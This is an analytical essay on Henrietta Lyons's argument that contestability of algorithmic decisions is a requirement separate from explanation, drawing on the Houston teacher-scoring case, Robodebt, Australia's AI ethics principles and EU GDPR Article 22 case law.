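# Henrietta Lyons on contestability as a separate requirement for responsible AI

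## What Lyons took from the review of government decisions

Henrietta Lyons is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how designers can improve them. She has legal training and has worked in several Australian government departments and agencies. At the University of Melbourne, she published research on algorithmic decisions with Tim Miller and Eduardo Velloso. On her university project page, *Developing human-centred explanations for decisions made using AI*, she describes her subject as the design of AI systems that let people contest decisions that significantly affect them. She claims that people must be able to contest these decisions, and that an organisation does not make this possible merely by disclosing that it uses an algorithm or explaining what the algorithm did.

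Suppose a bank refuses a woman a car loan based on a program's score. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Transparency is openness about the fact that an algorithm is in use and about how the bank uses it. The bank provides it by telling her that a program scores applications and what records the program draws on. Explainability is the capacity of a system, or of the people who run it, to give understandable reasons for an output. The system has it if the bank can also tell her that she was refused because she missed two credit-card payments.

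Now suppose the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name. She knows why the bank refused her and knows the reason is false, but she still has no loan. She needs somewhere to take her objection, and someone there with the power to change the result. Contestability is a person's ability to contest, appeal or challenge a decision made by or with an algorithm. It depends on explanation, since without the reason she would never have known to complain about the payments. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) hold that contestability requires avenues for contesting the decision and a process for reviewing it, as well as an explanation.

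### The Houston teachers

Lyons and her co-authors repeatedly discuss a case from Texas. Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly by the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. Roughly, SAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course, divided the difference by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty), and sorted the resulting scores into five bands. Scores below −2 counted as "well below" expected growth. In 2012 the district made poor value-added results a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

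Teachers could not check their scores because SAS treated its source code and methods as trade secrets and withheld them from the district and its staff. The district did not audit what it received. Even the teachers' expert witness, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could occur, but told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to re-run the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

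The teachers' union and a group of teachers sued, arguing mainly that the district had denied them due process, the US constitutional guarantee that government will not take away life, liberty or property (here, a job under contract) without a fair procedure. Texas law already gave a teacher facing termination a hearing, with the right to have a representative, cross-examine witnesses, present evidence and address the school board. The district also provided some transparency, through a general account of the method and a list of the students linked to each teacher. But teachers did not have enough information to show that a score was wrong, and without it the hearing was of little use.

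The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas accepted this argument in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). It relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples re-tested because they no longer existed. The court found that a description of EVAAS was not enough for the teachers, just as a description of the laboratory's general methods had not been enough for the controllers. It reasoned that if a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone, so it did not propose to make SAS disclose its code.

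Lyons's texts overstate the result and disagree about the numbers. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019) write in *Designing for Contestation* that twelve teachers and the union "successfully argued" that the district had violated their right to due process. The research team's article for a general audience, Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021), says seven teachers did so. The court counted nine individual teachers alongside the union. The union's president identified twelve members who had lost their contracts over low scores, and seven teachers first filed the suit in May 2014, according to a press release from the national union, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*.

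The district asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The court refused it on the central claim, procedural due process, and granted it on all the others, including the claim that the scores bore no rational relation to the goal of effective teaching. The court used strong language in favour of the due process claim but made no final finding that the district had violated the Constitution. The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and, as Education Week (2017) reported, to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination.

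### Seven features of administrative law

In the 2019 paper, written for a workshop on contestability in algorithmic systems, Lyons and her co-authors look for a model in administrative law, which governs official decisions such as who receives welfare, a visa or a licence. Such decisions, like algorithmic ones, tend to be made out of public view, and Australia has spent some forty years refining how people can challenge them. Lyons drew on her legal training and government experience to identify seven features that help or hinder such a challenge, and the authors then brainstormed the questions each feature would raise for an algorithm. They call this method informal.

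The list begins with standing. A person can seek review only of a decision that has affected her, and the tribunal can hear the case only where legislation gives it the power. Whoever designs an appeal system for an algorithm must likewise decide who may contest its outputs, and whether they may contest all of them or only those that affect certain rights and interests. The next item is a fair hearing. Good practice is for an official to warn a person that a decision is likely to go against her and to hear her response before making it. Lyons and her co-authors ask whether people subject to an algorithm's decisions need that chance too, and what would provide it. The last item is notice, given after the decision, of the outcome and how to start a review. With software, giving notice is partly a matter of deciding what the screen should show.

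The comparison is weakest on the statement of reasons. An Australian with standing to appeal can ask an official for the findings on the important facts, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision. If the decision came from a "black box", a system whose workings are secret or too complex to follow, perhaps nobody can write such a statement. Lyons and colleagues put some hope in explainable AI, a field that tries to extract reasons from these systems, and in counterfactual explanations, which describe what change in a person's data would have changed the result. They are more guarded in their 2021 paper, where they cite the Victorian Information Commissioner's view that a counterfactual is unlikely to be enough for a court challenge. The Houston case supports this view. A teacher could have learned from a counterfactual what score would have saved her job, but not whether SAS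 had calculated her actual score correctly.

The remaining features concern the review itself. Australia offers internal review by the agency that made the decision, which usually comes first, then external review by a tribunal, and judicial review by a court. When an algorithm made the decision, Lyons and her co-authors ask whether a human or another program should review it, and whether a program would return the same answer.

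These bodies differ in what they can review. A tribunal conducts merits review, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) describes as taking the original decision-maker's place and reaching the correct or preferable decision, using new evidence if there is any. A court normally considers only whether the agency acted lawfully. A similar question for AI systems is which parts a person may challenge. The woman with the car loan wants to correct an input. Someone else may object to the decision rules, the training data or how the developers built the model, and couldn't raise that objection through an appeal form that accepts only corrections to personal details.

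The last aspect of review is the remedy. A tribunal can make a fresh decision, whereas a court usually sends the matter back to the agency. Lyons and her co-authors ask what redress a person subject to an algorithm's decision could have, and whether a new decision could leave out an input that the system had used in error. This matters in practice, because in Houston the district had in effect ruled out correcting a single score.

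Lyons and her co-authors admit that the paper raises more questions than it answers, and that some features of a system built for human officials may not suit algorithms. Even so, the list is the best argument in the early work for treating contestability as a separate requirement. Only one of the seven items, the statement of reasons, is about explanation, and notice comes close to transparency. The other five would still need settling even if every model were perfectly explainable.

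The 2019 paper distinguishes "designing for contestation" from "designing for contestability", a phrase taken from earlier work by Tad Hirsch and colleagues on software that evaluates psychotherapists. Designing for contestability means letting expert users explore a machine-learning system, question it and give it feedback, so that the decisions improve. Designing for contestation means giving the person affected by a decision a way to appeal, which may involve no contact with the software. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because Hirsch's therapists were both expert users and the people being evaluated. By 2021, Lyons and her co-authors were using "contestability" for the ability to challenge an algorithmic decision, which is now its usual sense in their work.

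### Why an appeal button is not enough

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021) argue in *Fair and Responsible AI*, written for a 2020 workshop, that the design of an appeal process matters as well as its existence. An organisation could read the seven features and think it enough to add a link marked "appeal" to its website. Their main evidence about real appeals comes from *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, in which Sarah Myers West (2018) surveyed 519 social media users who had experienced content moderation, the removal of posts or suspension of accounts by a platform.

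Lyons reports that 230 of the survey's respondents appealed and 245 chose not to. Those who appealed complained that the platform had told them they could appeal but not how, that they got no reply, that the matter was never resolved, or that they could not reach a human. Some of those who did not appeal said they did not know how or did not expect an answer. These responses make it hard to treat a low number of appeals as a sign that users are satisfied. The figures do not describe social media users in general, and they do not isolate complaints about algorithms, since platforms use both people and software to moderate content.

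The 2020 workshop paper also explains why it is not obvious what a better process would be. If organisations made millions of automated decisions and left the appeals to the courts, the courts could not cope. An interface for disputing decisions inside the system itself would be quicker, but people might see it as less fair because it is new and lacks a human touch. Research on perceived fairness suggests that people also distrust an appeal to whoever made the original decision. Lyons and her co-authors do not choose between these designs, and propose to start by finding out what decision subjects and the wider community need.

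### Robodebt and the limits of individual appeals

A working appeal process can still leave a bad system running. From 2015 to 2020, the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients. Kyrou (2024), a judge, describes the method in the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme took the income an employer had reported to the tax office over a longer period, spread it evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the recipient had declared.

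Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. If the employer's figure covered the whole year, averaging would spread her $13,000 over 26 fortnights at $500 each, and she would appear to have hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. The department would raise a debt and add a 10% "recovery fee" unless she could explain the discrepancy to its satisfaction. Previously, a compliance officer reviewed such mismatches by hand. Lyons and colleagues considered the key legal fault to be that the scheme reversed the burden of proof, so that recipients had to show they owed nothing.

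Recipients could seek external review at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and it often worked. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier made more than 400 decisions that questioned the legal basis of income averaging and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, held the method unlawful. The department found no grounds to challenge his decision but kept averaging, taking the view that it could because not every member of the tribunal agreed with him. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions and the department did not mention them in later cases, so the next person to appeal had to make the case again from the beginning. Kyrou cites advice from May 2018 against appealing one loss because an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

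Lyons and her co-authors write that the government conceded the scheme was unlawful only after the launch of a class action. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records that the class action settled in 2020 and that the government reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging. Many of the people who received debt notices had never contested them.

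In 2021, Lyons and her co-authors concluded that contestability can protect people but "should be considered to be the last line of defence". They said that a system should first be lawful from its conception, and that its designers should have discussed it with the people it will affect. Independent oversight, auditing and monitoring should accompany contestability. They also warned that governments can use the existence of an appeals process to resist reform, as the AI Now Institute, a US research group, found some had done.

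Their 2019 paper had already argued for audits because individual cases may not reveal a systemic fault such as bias. In Robodebt, individual cases did reveal the fault, and the department's own lawyers had advised as early as December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Officials had already heard what an audit would have found. The scheme lacked anyone with both the knowledge and the power to stop it, so it is stronger evidence for independent oversight than for auditing alone.

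The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) came to a similar view. It recommended that wherever government automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of the process, and independent experts should have access to the business rules and algorithms. It listed these as separate items and also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. To address the buried rulings, it recommended that the department bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officers' attention and that the tribunal's successor publish them. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations outright or in principle.

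A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024. Kyrou said that March that the bill to create it would require the tribunal to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and report systemic problems to ministers, and would let it compel an agency to attend a hearing. It is less certain that agencies will heed its decisions. In December 2024 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on four agencies that face a large share of tribunal cases, and most had no agency-wide approach to learning from the results. In a postscript, the Ombudsman noted that the Department of Social Services had announced in October how it would review debts affected by another practice, called income apportionment. The department would follow its own interpretation of the law rather than an August tribunal decision that cast doubt on its method.

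## Australia's contestability principle and the argument for keeping it separate

In April 2019, while Robodebt was still issuing debts, an Australian Government discussion paper proposed eight voluntary principles for the ethical use of AI, including contestability as Principle 7. Lyons and her co-authors knew of no earlier framework of this kind that had made contestability a separate principle. They used the public's responses to the paper to find out what people took the word to mean. Their discussion of those responses includes their clearest argument for keeping contestability separate from explanation.

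### From "must" to "should"

The Australian Government adopted a revised list on 7 November 2019. The table compares the draft of Principle 7, which Lyons and colleagues reprint, with the final wording in *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019).

| | Draft, April 2019 | Adopted, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | "an algorithm impacts a person" | "an AI system significantly impacts a person, community, group or environment" |
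| Force | there "must" be a process | there "should" be a process |
| Kind of process | "efficient" | "timely" |
| Who can challenge | "that person" | "people" |
| What they can challenge | "the use or output of the algorithm" | "the use or outcomes of the AI system" |

The change from "must" to "should" had no legal effect because both versions were voluntary, although it looks like the biggest retreat from the draft. The government also did not single out contestability, since seven of the eight draft principles used "must" and all eight adopted ones use "should".

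The word "significantly" narrowed the principle. The draft let people challenge an algorithm that affected them in any way, but the adopted version requires someone to decide first whether the effect was significant. The Consumer Policy Research Centre had asked in its submission whether the consumer, the service or someone else would decide this. The government replied only that the threshold depends on the context.

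Other changes widened the principle. Microsoft had objected that "the algorithm" was too narrow, and the adopted text refers to the whole AI system. Replacing "that person" with "people" could allow a group or a representative to bring the challenge, as a number of submitters had wanted. "Outcomes" arguably covers what an official did with a program's output as well as the output itself. The word "efficient" remains in the explanatory note, alongside "accessible", which many submitters thought more important.

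Both versions put transparency and explainability together in a separate principle, number 6. The draft said organisations should tell people when an algorithm affected them and what information it used. The final version adds reasonable justifications for outcomes, such as the key factors in a decision. An organisation could do all of this and still offer no way to object. However, the government wrote under Principle 7 that people need enough access to the algorithm's information and inferences "to make contestability effective", so it treated explanation as a condition of a useful challenge.

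### What the submissions wanted

The government took comments on the draft until 31 May 2019 and received more than 130 written submissions, 116 of them with permission to publish. Lyons read all 116 and searched them for "contest", "appeal", "recourse", "redress", "compensation" and similar terms. Sixty-five used at least one of these terms. She coded the relevant passages and grouped the codes into themes, a method called thematic analysis.

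Most of these submissions came from academics and companies. The authors warn that the submissions do not represent the public and include few from the vulnerable people whom algorithmic decisions often affect most. The search also excluded 51 published submissions that never used the terms, so the study cannot show how much contestability mattered to respondents as a whole. Because it attributes findings to "many" or "a couple of" submissions, without counts, the study is best used to identify the positions people took.

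The submissions disagreed about whether contestability is an end in itself or a means. Many accepted it as a principle, mostly without giving a reason. One individual, John Harvey, tied it to democracy, arguing that power over other people's lives should be open to challenge. Others saw it as a part of accountability or fairness, or as a tool for exercising autonomy. The authors count a Monash University group among those who valued contestability for itself, but the group argued from consequences, saying that failing AI systems could otherwise go undetected for long periods.

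The submissions agreed more widely that contestability protects individuals from organisations with greater power and better information. Many wanted legislation to make it enforceable. Many others argued that a challenge achieves little without redress, such as a new decision, compensation or a reversal of the effects. Some wanted new limits on trade secrets, which had obstructed the Houston teachers. Some also worried about leaving everything to the victims. A forum run by the accounting firm KPMG wanted organisations to look for harm themselves, and the Australian Library and Information Association proposed a ninth principle, on independent oversight.

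For the review itself, most submitters proposed procedures that already exist for human decisions. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, proposed that government decisions go to internal review, then an independent regulator, then a court. For private decisions, it proposed internal dispute resolution, then a regulator. The college of radiologists wanted complaints about medical care to stay with the existing health bodies. Several submitters insisted on a human reviewer, although National Australia Bank warned that a human who remakes a decision may introduce bias and reach results that nobody can reproduce.

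Lyons and colleagues offer several explanations for this preference. The existing procedures may be the best ones, people may like what they already know, or they may have been unable to imagine anything else. The data cannot show which explanation is right. Lyons and colleagues also repeat their earlier worry that procedures built for human officials may not suit algorithms.

Together, the submissions describe a sequence. An organisation makes a decision, tells the person about it and about her right to contest it, and explains the decision well enough for her to judge whether to contest it. She asks for a review through a clear channel. Someone reviews the decision, and the organisation tells her the result, which she can also contest, until no further review is available. No submission described what the channel would look like, including whether she would use a screen or a letter.

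### How an explanation could displace an appeal

The disagreement over whether contestability is an end or a means extends well beyond Australia. Lyons and her co-authors cite Anna Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, at least fifteen of which mention contestability, redress or remedy. Some treat it as a principle and others as a way to achieve transparency, accountability or fairness.

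The authors compare what each choice would let an organisation do, without trying to settle who is right. Suppose a government lists transparency as a principle and mentions appeals only as one way to serve it. An organisation that signs up can then explain its decisions, consider the principle satisfied and treat appeals as optional. Explaining probably also costs less than hearing appeals, since nobody has to reopen a case. If contestability is a separate principle, an explanation does not satisfy it, and an organisation that claims to follow the whole list has to provide some way to challenge its decisions. The authors are cautious here, writing that an explanation "may satisfy" transparency and that a standalone principle makes it "difficult" to pick and choose.

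A hypothetical university uses a program that averages each applicant's five school grades and admits everyone with an average of 85 or more. One applicant earned 90 in mathematics and 84, 86, 87 and 88 in her other subjects, for an average of 87. A clerk typed the mathematics grade as 60, so the program calculated an average of 81 and rejected her. The university writes to tell her that a program made the decision, that her average was 81 and that a 60 in mathematics lowered it. The letter comes from an address that accepts no replies, and it names no office that can check the grade. If contestability were only a way of being transparent, the university could claim that this letter met its obligation.

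The machine-learning concept of recourse does not fill the gap, because it shows a person how to get a different decision on the assumption that the first was correct. Berk Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision through inputs she can act on. Their software produces a "flipset", a list of changes that would reverse the result. The applicant's flipset would include raising her mathematics grade from 60 to 80. She could resit the exam and apply again next year, but she has already scored 90.

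Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano noticed this assumption and added an "appeal" for decisions based on faulty data. Lyons and colleagues regard contestability, with its avenues and review process, as broader than either. Many submissions would have extended it to the decision rules as well. An applicant whose 60 was accurate could then still argue that mathematics should not count towards a place to study history.

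### What an explanation has to contain

The applicant, like the woman refused a car loan, needed to know the reason before she could object to it. Lyons and colleagues therefore call explainability an "enabler" of contestability, but they are less sure that current explanations are good enough. They warn that basic technical explanations will limit the grounds on which a person can object. If the university had written only that the applicant's average was four points too low, the statement would have been true, but she would probably have blamed her exam performance.

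The authors, citing the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, note that an organisation could also, in theory, deliberately choose the content and presentation of an explanation to make a challenge less likely. Even an organisation with a well-run appeals office could keep people from using it by explaining decisions badly. The authors give no example of an organisation doing this on purpose, though Lyons later ran experiments on how explanations affect people's views of an appeal. They also distinguish explaining how a result came about from justifying it, and leave open whether an explanation that helps someone decide to appeal contains enough information for the review that follows.

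In the book chapter *Shaping Our Tools*, Daniel Kluttz, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan prefer contestability to transparency for professionals who use decision software. An explanation only describes the system's reasoning, whereas a contestable system lets professionals question and correct it as they work. Lyons and colleagues add that interacting with the system in this way promotes a feeling of shared responsibility.

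At the university, the professional would be an admissions officer, who might notice a 60 beside four grades in the eighties and check it. That would help the applicant, but she could not make the officer check. The chapter therefore supports Lyons's view that explanation is not enough, but it does not show that the person affected by a decision needs a right to start a challenge.

### Is the difference conceptual or practical?

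A joint submission by the Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University (ANU) challenges the argument for listing contestability separately. The two institutions held that accountability entails transparency, explainability and contestability, and that all three matter only as far as they contribute to it. If they are right, an organisation without an appeal process is not accountable, however well it explains itself, and no other tool can replace an appeal. Lyons and her co-authors write that other tools could replace contestability if it were either a "dimension" of another principle or a "mechanism" that supports one. This may be true of a mechanism, but they overlook that a necessary part of a principle has no substitute.

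Their practical worry still holds despite the objection, because organisations tend to comply with what is written down. The draft accountability principle was only that those responsible for an algorithm should be identifiable and accountable for its impacts. The university could name its director of admissions, publish an annual audit and believe it had complied, without its compliance officer ever working out that accountability entails an appeal process.

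The applicant's case also counts against the claim that contestability matters only for accountability. She wants her place, and she has just as much reason to want the clerk's mistake corrected if it was innocent and nobody deserves blame. Lyons and her co-authors give procedural fairness, dignity and autonomy as further reasons for letting people contest decisions, and each applies to her.

The Law Council made a more damaging objection, telling the government that "there can be no proper form of contestability without enforceability". An organisation that can ignore Principle 6 can also ignore Principle 7, so listing them separately only affects organisations that want to say they follow the principles but would prefer not to pay for appeals. There are probably many of these, but an applicant still can't enforce the principles against them.

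The argument about substitution is a practical reason for listing contestability separately, and the authors introduce it with the words "from a practical perspective". Contestability differs conceptually from explanation because a person can have a full explanation of a decision and no means of challenging it, wherever a government places contestability in its list. A binding right of appeal listed under accountability would protect the applicant better than a voluntary contestability principle with its own heading.

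### Where the principle stands in December 2026

The government has reorganised its advice to industry twice since 2019. In September 2024 it issued the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, ten "guardrails" for organisations that use AI. *What is Australia’s Voluntary AI Safety Standard?*, by the software vendor FairNow, describes Guardrail 7 as giving people affected by AI a way to challenge its decisions. In October 2025 the government condensed the ten guardrails into six practices, none of which has contestability in its title.

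The introductory edition of the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) lists contestability as item 2.2, under a practice on understanding impacts, and explanation as item 4.5, under a practice on sharing information. The centre, a federal body, tells organisations to create channels for challenging AI decisions, make those channels stronger where the impact is more serious, and be able to put things right. Contestability no longer has its own heading, but an organisation still cannot complete one item by doing the other, which was the point of arguing for separate listing.

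The National Artificial Intelligence Centre orders the steps oddly, though, with channels for challenges under "getting started" and explanations under "next steps". A company that took only the starting steps would disclose its use of AI and accept challenges, but people might not know what to challenge. The more detailed edition of the centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) combines the two by advising developers to build in ways for people to "understand, challenge and appeal" decisions. It also advises organisations to study challenges for signs of systemic problems.

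All of this remains voluntary, and figures in the same edition support the Law Council's objection. In a 2025 survey, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. The survey covered responsible AI in general, so the share with a working appeal process could be higher or lower.

The status of the 2019 principles is uncertain. On its page about them, last updated in December 2025, the government describes them in the past tense and presents the new guidance as a development of them. But they still form the basis of advice to public servants. The *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* lists all eight. A federal assurance framework that began as a pilot has a separate step for contestability. The Australian Government's page for that step, *8. Contestability*, requires agencies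 to state whether they will notify people when AI has materially influenced an administrative action with a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

Binding duties will start on 10 December 2026, under amendments to the Privacy Act that Parliament passed in 2024. They cover federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million and some others. A duty arises when such a body has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. It applies only if the program uses personal information about an individual and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests. HopgoodGanim Lawyers point out in *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* that the duties may apply to ordinary software and even where a human makes the final decision.

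The body must list in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone and the kinds they substantially help to make. These duties include no right to challenge the decisions. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, says in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) that the new obligation "gives no right to contestability or to request information", and that organisations need not notify the people concerned. If the Act covered her university, the rejected applicant could read in its privacy policy that a program uses school grades to decide admissions, but the new duties would not entitle her to learn her own average or to have anyone check it.

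The OAIC expects disclosure to help people use rights they have under other laws. A person can challenge an administrative decision, automated or not, through merits review, a court or an ombudsman, and can take a complaint of unlawful discrimination to the Australian Human Rights Commission. The OAIC gives few examples for decisions by private companies. Besides discrimination law, it mentions an insurance industry code that lets customers request a review of property claims after a catastrophe.

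Even a legal duty to disclose may not achieve much by itself. In October 2025 the OAIC examined the information published by 23 government agencies that have statutory authority to automate decisions. Freedom-of-information law already requires these agencies to publish information about how they operate, but only 17% disclosed that they used automated decision-making. The OAIC judged that another 9% were probably using it without disclosing it, and could not establish whether the remaining 74% used it.

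Parliament made disclosure compulsory but added no appeal, much as Lyons and her co-authors feared organisations would do. This also counts against their remedy of keeping contestability separate, because it had been a separate principle for five years when Parliament passed the amendments and was still left out of the law. Western Australia has gone further. State rules with a start date of 1 July 2026 require the bodies they cover to notify people of significant automated decisions about them, explain on request how they use automation, and let people ask for human intervention, a safeguard already in European law.

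## The right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right to contest some automated decisions and to ask for human involvement. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and binds both companies and public bodies.

### What the article requires

Paragraph 1 gives a person the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a welfare payment has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble lists automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects. An organisation can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every output. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities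 requires a human with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Paragraph 2 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, paragraph 3 requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 4 bars these decisions from using sensitive data, such as health records, unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

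The safeguards in paragraph 3 overlap, but a bank could provide one without the others. An employee might recheck the refused car loan without hearing from the applicant, or might record her comments without considering them. If contesting is to add anything, the bank must consider her objection and be willing to change the result. The regulation does not state this explicitly or define "contest".

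Paragraph 3 also does not cover decisions authorised by law, which include many government decisions. The authorising law must contain its own suitable safeguards. Lyons and colleagues omit this exception from their summary of the article, although a European government running a scheme like Robodebt would probably have tried to rely on it.

The rights to information are in other articles. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people that it makes decisions of this kind and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets a person ask for this information. The preamble mentions an explanation of the decision alongside the right to challenge it, but a preamble creates no rights on its own.

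On this reading, a bank that explains its scoring perfectly satisfies Article 15 but does nothing to meet Article 22(3). That fits the claim that contestability is separate from explanation, but Lyons and her co-authors do not base their argument on how the regulation is laid out.

### A right without a procedure

Lyons and her co-authors cite Article 22 mainly to show that contestation can be a legal right. In 2021 they called the GDPR a notable exception to the general lack of direct regulation of private-sector algorithms. In the 2019 paper, Lyons and her colleagues cited Article 22 as one of the legal requirements that an appeal system must meet.

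The guidance on the right to contest gives designers little detail. Lyons and colleagues report that it points to internal review by the organisation that made the decision, without specifying how to carry it out. The data protection authorities do expect the reviewer to assess all the relevant data, including anything added by the person contesting the decision. They also recommend a link to an appeals process, with agreed timescales and a named contact, but only as good practice.

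This leaves companies to design the appeals against their own decisions. Margot Kaminski, a US legal scholar whom Lyons and her co-authors quote, questioned whether a company can provide adequate process and fair results when its interests differ from its users'. The social media users in West's survey got no instructions or no reply, which is the sort of treatment Kaminski feared, though the survey did not test compliance with the GDPR.

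Kaminski and Jennifer Urban later observed that US proposals for regulating algorithms had converged on system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments, and largely ignored individual challenges, whereas the GDPR includes both. An audit that finds a lender's system accurate on average does not help the woman who was refused a loan because of someone else's missed payments. Kaminski and Urban treat the right to challenge a significant decision as a core principle of the rule of law, and they see merit in extending it to AI decisions by private companies.

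They also compared the GDPR with older schemes in which private companies handle disputes, such as the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers credit-card charges. If a cardholder disputes a charge in writing within 60 days, the card issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles. The issuer still judges the dispute, but Congress set the deadlines. The GDPR generally gives organisations one month to respond to requests, which they can extend, but it prescribes no steps for a review. Kaminski's worry is therefore a reason to write a more detailed right, but it does not show that internal review is hopeless.

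Lyons and colleagues also draw on the article's history to suggest that contesting a decision can be an exercise of autonomy, "a right rather than a protection". They rely on Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, who studied Article 22 and its predecessor in a 1995 directive. The pair found that the main motive for the earlier rule was concern that automated profiling would weaken people's influence over decisions about them.

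The purpose of contesting matters when the system is right. A bank with a very accurate system has little reason to let applicants contest its decisions if contesting only protects them from errors. But if contesting is part of having a say in one's own affairs, applicants should be able to challenge even a refusal that turns out to be correct. The article's history supports this autonomy view better than its wording does, since paragraph 3 describes contesting as a way to "safeguard" a person's rights, freedoms and interests. Lyons and her co-authors keep both views.

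### Review afterwards, or contestability by design

On a narrow reading, the right begins once the organisation has made its decision, and a competent internal appeal satisfies it. Marco Almada reads the right more broadly and argues for "contestability by design". He thinks developers should at least build a system so that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention. He would also involve a representative sample of the people affected in the design process, to find risks early and leave fewer decisions to contest.

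If the bank had consulted past applicants before launching its scoring program, one with a common surname might have warned that matching credit records by name alone mixes people up. The bank could then have matched dates of birth as well, and the woman would have got her car loan without appealing.

Lyons and colleagues endorse this preventive part of Almada's proposal, but they are more reserved about his suggestion that a trusted third party's algorithm could review decisions automatically. Such a review could check whether a system had followed its rules, without exposing trade secrets, but they expect it to raise the same objections about dignity, autonomy and fairness as the original decision. They see good design as supplementing an appeal process rather than replacing it.

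Kars Alfrink and colleagues extended contestability by design to the whole life of a system. They drew on the research literature to build a framework of five system features and six development practices. The features include explanations, a way to request human review and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. The practices include safeguards before development, quality checks after release and oversight by third parties. Much of this framework is closer to the auditing and monitoring that Lyons and her co-authors list alongside contestability than to contestability as they define it.

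The GDPR gives the broader reading some support, mostly outside Article 22. Article 25 requires organisations to build in safeguards for people's rights from the time they plan their processing. Article 35 requires them to seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate" when they assess a high-risk project. But the right in Article 22(3) is to contest "the decision", and a regulator would struggle to show that a bank had breached it if the bank consulted nobody but ran a competent appeals office. Contestability by design seems to be a good way to comply with Article 22 rather than a requirement of it.

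### What the Court of Justice has decided

Two rulings by the EU's highest court, both later than the Lyons papers discussed so far, have clarified the right. SCHUFA (case C-634/21) concerned a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, she asked the agency about her data. The agency gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

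On 7 December 2023 the Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges wanted to close a gap in which the lender could not explain the score and the agency had no duty to explain it. They also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Laws that authorise automated decisions must provide at least the three safeguards in Article 22(3), which largely resolves the concern about government decisions.

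If the bank had bought the woman's score from an agency, the SCHUFA ruling could help her considerably, because she could contest the score with the agency, which holds the record of the missed payments. But if a loan officer genuinely weighs the score against other evidence, the decision falls outside Article 22, and she has no right under that article to contest the result. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply.

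Lyons and her co-authors have a wider idea of contestability, which includes decisions that humans make with an algorithm's help. Some of the Australian submitters also wanted these decisions to be contestable. Lyons and her co-authors quote two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, who argued for a right to human review even when a human had made the final decision.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could require the credit agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

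The ruling expressly ties explanation to the ability to contest. The judges reasoned that when a decision is solely automated, the main purpose of the information in Article 15 is to let the person exercise her rights under Article 22(3) effectively. She could not do that without understanding the reasons for the decision. Lyons and her co-authors had made much the same point when they called explainability an enabler of contestability. But because the dispute was about access to information, the Court did not decide how a company must handle a challenge.

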